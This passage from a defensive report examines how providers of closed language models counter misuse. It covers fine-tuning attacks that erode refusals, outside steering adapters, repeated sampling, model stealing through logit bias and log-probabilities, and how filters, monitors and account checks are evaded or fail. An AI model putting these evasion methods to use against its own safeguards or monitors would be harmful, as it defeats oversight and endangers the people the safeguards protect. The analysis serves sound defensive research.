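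Several of the study's conclusions depend on its assumption that the attacker holds the weights. Such an attacker chooses the data, loss, learning rate and length of training, and nobody can intervene. A provider running a fine-tuning service can cap the length and learning rate, reject a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples, keep a defence active at every step, and test the model before releasing it. Zloczower and colleagues left Antibody's weighting out of their analysis because it works only if the provider controls the training.

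Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that this control matters. When they extended training from 10 passes to 100, the share of harmful answers rose considerably under Booster, which acts only before training, but stayed below 10% under Antibody, which also acts during training. Their hardest settings still weakened Antibody, so a provider would need to set limits that suit its defence. According to OpenAI's guide, customers can train an already tuned model further. Under such a policy, the limits would have to apply to all of a model's fine-tuning jobs combined.

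Some researchers have responded by training models against stronger simulated attacks. Antibody prepares for one simulated harmful step, while the older TAR simulates a sequence of them. AntiDote, from 2026, trains the model against an adversary that generates harmful LoRA add-ons tailored to the model's internal activity. Zloczower and colleagues tested neither TAR nor AntiDote, but they argue that enough fine-tuning can wear away protection built on any finite simulation. CTRAP, another 2026 method and one of the six defences that eroded, simulates a harmful step and trains the model so that its general abilities would collapse afterwards. Simulation should be more useful inside a fine-tuning service, because the provider can make the simulated attack at least as long as the longest job it allows.

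### What customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, starting with new organisations on 7 May 2026 and ending with the last active customers on 6 January 2027. On 2 July 2026, according to OpenAI, organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create new fine-tuning jobs.

Models that customers have tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, the retirement date is 14 January 2027, so a model trained on the last possible day would have little more than a week of ordinary use. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for longer access. It had scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026.

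OpenAI's public notice gives no reason for the closure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer customers needed fine-tuning. NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same explanation. The explanation does not mention safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI considered the service too dangerous.

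In May 2026, Sawers reported that business customers could still fine-tune other closed models, such as Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. By then, Google had restricted the settings on its fine-tuning service in response to the attacks on Gemini.

Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, on a longer schedule than OpenAI's. In a February timetable, Microsoft (2026) allowed existing customers to train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and to use the tuned models until 31 March 2027. It planned to allow training of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until it retired those models, and to let customers use their tuned versions for another year after that.

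## What can a provider do about steering from outside?

The provider of a closed model has to base its defences on the requests that an outside adapter's software sends, the text the model writes in reply, and the account that pays for both, because it never sees the adapter itself.

### The traces an adapter leaves

A scorer such as BBox-Adapter produces unusual traffic. Suppose someone uses one to get a six-sentence rhyming recipe, keeping three drafts at each step and sampling three continuations of each. The first request asks for three opening sentences. Each later sentence takes three requests, one per draft, and each request repeats the original question with a slightly longer draft attached. In total, the provider receives 16 requests and its model writes 48 sentences, of which the user keeps six.

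Training an advisor leaves more traces with the provider than using one does. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training on 200 examples takes 32,000 calls, so the provider would receive each question about 160 times with different advice. But if someone trains the advisor on another company's model, that company receives those calls instead. The provider then receives only one or two ordinary-looking prompts per question from the finished advisor.

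Many honest customers send repetitive traffic too. Some sample several answers and take the most common one, and others rerun the same test questions whenever they change a prompt. OpenAI even discounts repeated text. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists a price of $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, but only $0.20 if the company's servers have recently processed and stored the same opening text. Another OpenAI service lets a customer ask up to 400 questions about the same material in one request. A provider that blocked accounts for sending near-identical requests would lose good customers.

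Refusals are a better clue. If a model complies with a harmful request one time in 100, an adapter that samples nine answers to each of 20 such requests will collect about 178 refusals out of 180. A recipe app would almost never be refused that often, but a safety researcher would. Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment would produce far more refusals than the adapter if it were run on a closed model. A provider needs to know who the customer is to tell a researcher from someone misusing an adapter.

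### What token scores give away

A provider can also reduce what its interface reveals. The best-known reason to do so comes from research on stealing models, a separate problem from jailbreaking. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could recover the last layer of some closed models from OpenAI and Google.

The method depends on how a model produces its logits. After all its other computations, the model has a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g(p)$, for the prompt $p$. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

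$$\ell(p) = W\, g(p)$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than $h$, so the logits cannot vary freely. For example, a toy model with a four-word vocabulary and two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, might have the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. For any prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. Someone who saw the logits for enough prompts would notice that the first two always determine the other two, and would know that $h$ is 2.

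The researchers collected a real model's logits for many prompts in one large table and counted the table's independent directions. For an open Pythia model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the count was 2,047. It was one short because of the way the model normalises those numbers.

No provider showed customers the full list of logits. But some interfaces returned log-probabilities for a few top tokens and also accepted a logit bias, which can raise other tokens into that top few. Together, the two features revealed much more than either did alone. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the last layer would cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, depending on its size. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two small GPT-3 models. They also worked out the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal list, which OpenAI confirmed. They did not publish that size,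 and they destroyed the data.

The team warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google limited requests that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. The attack is still possible but much more expensive. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum gives an unofficial account of the change. According to this user, the log-probabilities that the interface returns no longer reflect the bias. In the earlier example of "The sky is", a bias of 2 would still raise the chance of "clear" from 9% to 42%, but the interface would report −2.41, the log-probability of the original 9%.

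When someone learns a model's last layer, the provider's loss is mainly commercial. Knowing that layer does not make the model comply with a harmful request, because the layer only turns internal numbers into scores. The researchers doubt that their method could reach the layers below it.

The 2024 restriction also does little against steering. Proxy tuning needs log-probabilities but no logit bias, because the user's own software picks each token. Once learned, a fixed bias vector needs a logit bias but no log-probabilities. To stop these methods, a provider would have to remove the feature each one uses. It could instead keep the features and train the model to deflect harmful requests, as Rachidy and colleagues did. Neither step would affect a scorer or an advisor, since both use only text.

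### What current interfaces expose

OpenAI and Google have since gone further and stopped returning log-probabilities for many of their newer models.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Usually for the chosen token, but requests for alternatives often failed | Users' tests, March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documentation, autumn 2026 |
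| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | OpenAI's documentation, autumn 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | A user's test, by August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Google's forum, by August 2026 |

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so they never return log-probabilities.

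The evidence on the GPT-5 series is less consistent. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* began with a report of server errors when asking GPT-5.2 for log-probabilities. Another user tested four models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and got the chosen token's log-probability from all four. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave server errors when asked for more than one. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives. Yet Microsoft, which sells the same models through Azure, lists log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models, on a page that covers models up to GPT-5.5. The two services may differ, or Microsoft's list may apply only when the models are reasoning.

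OpenAI still offers a logit bias on some models. Its help page says that customers can set a value from −100 to 100 for each token on "supported Chat Completions models", but doesn't list those models. Biasing single words gives customers little control over the output. OpenAI notes that a model completing a sentence about soup might write "saucepan" if "pot" has a bias of −100.

Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its service for businesses, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Around 24 October, users of the separate Gemini API found that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning log-probabilities there, although it still returned them on Vertex AI. One user wrote in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access had been intermittent for almost a year. By April 2026, Vertex AI had also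 stopped returning them for Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro, and users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked until that day.

In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug. A reply on Google's forum said that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. Google (2026) released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, after that exchange.

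Neither company gives a reason in its statements. Preventing model stealing may be one motive, but OpenAI also stopped letting users of GPT-6 Astra set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. That setting doesn't reveal scores, so both changes may be due to how OpenAI runs its reasoning models.

### What the restrictions cost honest users

Customers use log-probabilities to judge how far to trust an answer. One customer lost these confidence scores when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* what to use instead.

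Confidence scores are useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Checking this normally requires the model's probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check it on yes-or-no questions when the interface hides the probabilities but still accepts a logit bias.

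If the logits for "yes" and "no" are $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, the probability of "yes" is

$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})}}$$

To test whether $S$ is at least some threshold $t$, the user adds a bias of $-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ to "yes" and requests the model's highest-scoring answer. For a threshold of 80%, the bias is about −1.39. If the model still answers "yes", the probability of "yes" before the bias was at least 80%. Each request reveals only whether $S$ reaches one threshold, but the user can combine results from different thresholds and questions.

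The method needs far more data than a check with full access. With $N$ questions, the squared error of the calibration estimate shrinks at a rate of about $N^{-2/5}$, compared with $N^{-2/3}$ when the probabilities are visible. Making the squared error ten times smaller therefore takes about 316 times as many questions for a user with only the bias, compared with about 32 times as many for a user with full access. The rates come from upper limits on the error, but simulations with a well-calibrated model followed them closely.

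Correcting an overconfident model was easier than measuring its calibration. The standard correction, temperature scaling, multiplies the difference between the two logits by a constant $\alpha$. If a model gives probabilities of 95% but is right only 80% of the time, an $\alpha$ of 0.47 turns the 95% into 80%. In tests on four open models, the team estimated $\alpha$ from 1,024 questions, with one biased request per question. Scaling by that estimate achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with visible probabilities. An alternative method that first reconstructs each probability needed five or six requests per question to do as well.

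If a provider withheld only log-probabilities, customers could therefore still use logit bias as a partial substitute, at least for yes-or-no questions. Removing logit bias too would prevent this. A provider that wanted to keep such checks possible could instead limit how often a customer sends the same question with different biases, since the check takes one request per question and reconstructing a hidden probability takes several. Plaud and colleagues apply their correction by setting the model's temperature, which customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot change.

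Outside auditors also lose information, because scores can reveal influences that a model's answers don't show. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must ignore unreliable information. In one example, an agent is told to email a contract to Alice. A trusted directory gives her address, and an untrusted note names other recipients. The agent may pick the right address even though the note nearly changed its choice.

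To measure this, the team used the log-odds of the correct action. For an action that takes one token with probability $q$, this is

$$v = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Across 450 tasks, adding an untrusted statement in favour of a wrong action lowered the score of the correct action by 1.1 on average. For a one-token action, that drop would lower a probability of 95% to 86%, so the agent would usually still act correctly. An auditor who saw only the agent's actions would miss most such shifts. Switching the label on a competing statement from trusted to untrusted changed the action in only 5.4% of cases.

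Liao and colleagues ran their score-based tests on open-weight models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they used a substitute test that makes the model choose between fixed options. This test separated high results from low ones only for GPT-4o mini. A provider could avoid this problem by giving approved auditors access to scores that it hides from the public.

### Filtering requests and answers

Filters can deal with a much wider range of misuse than interface limits can. A filter here is a separate classifier that scores text for harmful content. Microsoft's sample output from Azure shows one filter for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Both check for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The prompt filter also checks for attempted jailbreaks, and the answer filter also checks for copied text and code.

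Some filters leave the decision to the customer. Since June 2026, OpenAI's customers have been able to request moderation scores for both a prompt and its answer. OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes classifiers that intervene directly. They check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while GPT-5.6 writes its answers, and can block an answer or pause it for several seconds to review the text so far.

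A filter on the answer helps against every route in which the provider's model writes the text, whether a scorer picked the opening sentence, an advisor reworded the request, or a customer's fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. The filter is a separate model with its own weights, so a logit bias or fine-tuning job applied to the main model does not change the filter.

Proxy tuning is harder to filter because the user's software chooses each token and sends the growing text back for the next set of scores. A harmful passage builds up in the requests while each reply contains almost none of it, so a filter has to read the request and the reply together.

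Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-known filters of this kind. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden test questions.

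That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a second one and tested it on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

In 2026, Anthropic described a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when neither looks harmful alone. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic reported that this takes one fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

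The company reported these figures for its own product. The automated attacks were also fixed in advance, so they are weaker evidence of how the system would handle determined attackers than the hours of human testing are. Even so, the results are far better than those of older general-purpose filters such as OpenAI's moderation service, which missed most of the harmful prompts in GradSafe's tests. Those tests covered a different mix of harms, however.

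A filter also makes repeated sampling less effective. If the model complies with probability $p$ and the filter misses a share $m$ of harmful answers, each try succeeds with probability $p \times m$. In Anthropic's automated test, about one in 20 of the attacks that worked without the classifiers still worked with them on, so we can set $m$ to 5%.

| Chance that the model complies | Success in 9 tries, no filter | Success in 9 tries, filter that misses 5% |
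|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.6% | 0.45% |
| 9 in 10 | over 99.9% | 34% |

The first row resembles a scorer working on a well-trained model, and the second resembles a model whose refusals have been removed by fine-tuning. In the second row, nearly all the protection comes from the filter, and nine tries give a one-in-three chance of getting past it. These calculations assume that the filter misses harmful text at random. A filter might instead miss every example of one kind of harmful text and catch every example of another.

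### Where filters fail

Most filters cover only certain subjects. The classifiers that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 screen for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so they would do nothing about hateful text, the target domain that Sun and colleagues' warning most readily brings to mind. General moderation covers hate, but a provider may leave customers to apply it.

A provider also can't detect some harms from any single answer. For example, generated restaurant reviews may become deceptive only when someone posts them under false names. A user can collect ordinary-looking pieces in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere.

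The hardest cases are requests that both attackers and defenders make. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may occasionally interrupt legitimate work, because defensive and offensive security can look alike at first. A stricter cut-off would stop more attackers, but also more of the people who repair software. A filter that checks only the text cannot avoid this trade-off, because the difference lies in who is asking and how they will use the answer.

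If the interface sends an answer to the user as the model writes it, a filter that reads only the complete text acts too late. OpenAI's pauses address this but slow down the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the company also runs a background monitor that checks for misconduct by the model itself during long tasks and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. This kind of check causes no delay, but the model may already have produced something harmful by the time the monitor reacts.

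### Watching accounts

An account's history can show patterns that single exchanges don't. If one user triggers the biology filter once in a year of coursework and another triggers it 40 times in an afternoon, the provider can treat them differently even though the blocked requests look similar.

To do this, the provider has to know which requests come from the same person. Many people reach a closed model through another company's app, and all of an app's traffic may arrive under one account. If one of an app's 50,000 users runs a harmful adapter, suspending the account would cut off the other 49,999. OpenAI therefore asks app developers to send a stable identifier for each end user, in a form that protects the user's privacy. Since June 2026, a dashboard has shown developers which identifiers were attached to blocked requests. The scheme depends on honest developers, because someone who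 controls the app could give every request a new identifier.

Limits on volume are a weaker control. OpenAI's monthly usage limits rise as a customer buys more credit, which slows down anyone who opens a new account to sample on a huge scale. But a harmful search of a few thousand tries costs so little that it would probably fit within a new account's limit.

Attackers can also divide their traffic among many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, no more than a busy honest customer might send. The companies were copying Claude rather than jailbreaking it, but an attacker training an adapter also collects a closed model's answers in bulk. Anthropic eventually connected the accounts,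 so coordinated use can be detected, but detection can take long enough for attackers to collect millions of answers first.

Providers' reports of this sort, and Anthropic's September 2026 description of blocked cyberattacks and surveillance, are biased because they cover only the misuse that the provider found. They can't show what share of all misuse the provider catches.

Monitoring over weeks also requires records. OpenAI lets some organisations use its models under an arrangement called zero data retention. Filters that act immediately can still work under this arrangement, but a provider that keeps no record of past exchanges has little history to search for patterns.

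### Identity checks and terms of use

When honest and hostile requests look alike, a provider can decide in advance whom to trust. OpenAI reserves some models for approved customers. Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, has two levels. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, gives access to general-purpose models for most defensive work. The higher level, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval and covers models trained for security testing, which customers may use only on systems they are authorised to test. GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model released in October 2026, is open only to organisations that OpenAI has approved for internal research.

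This arrangement lets a provider keep strict filters for the public without shutting out specialists. It also helps safety researchers whose traffic resembles an attacker's, because the provider can approve their research beforehand. But it moves the risk to the approval process. Someone using a stolen account, or a dishonest employee at an approved organisation, would have access to a more capable model, possibly with fewer filters.

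Terms of use allow a provider to act on suspicious behaviour without proving that anyone was harmed. For instance, customers who use reasoning models usually see only a summary of the intermediate steps. Microsoft warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means may break its acceptable use policy, and that it may restrict or suspend customers it catches. A provider could write a similar rule against using its model's answers to train an adapter that defeats refusals. The rule would deter identifiable businesses, which have contracts and reputations to lose, but would do little to deter someone who can open another account under a different name.
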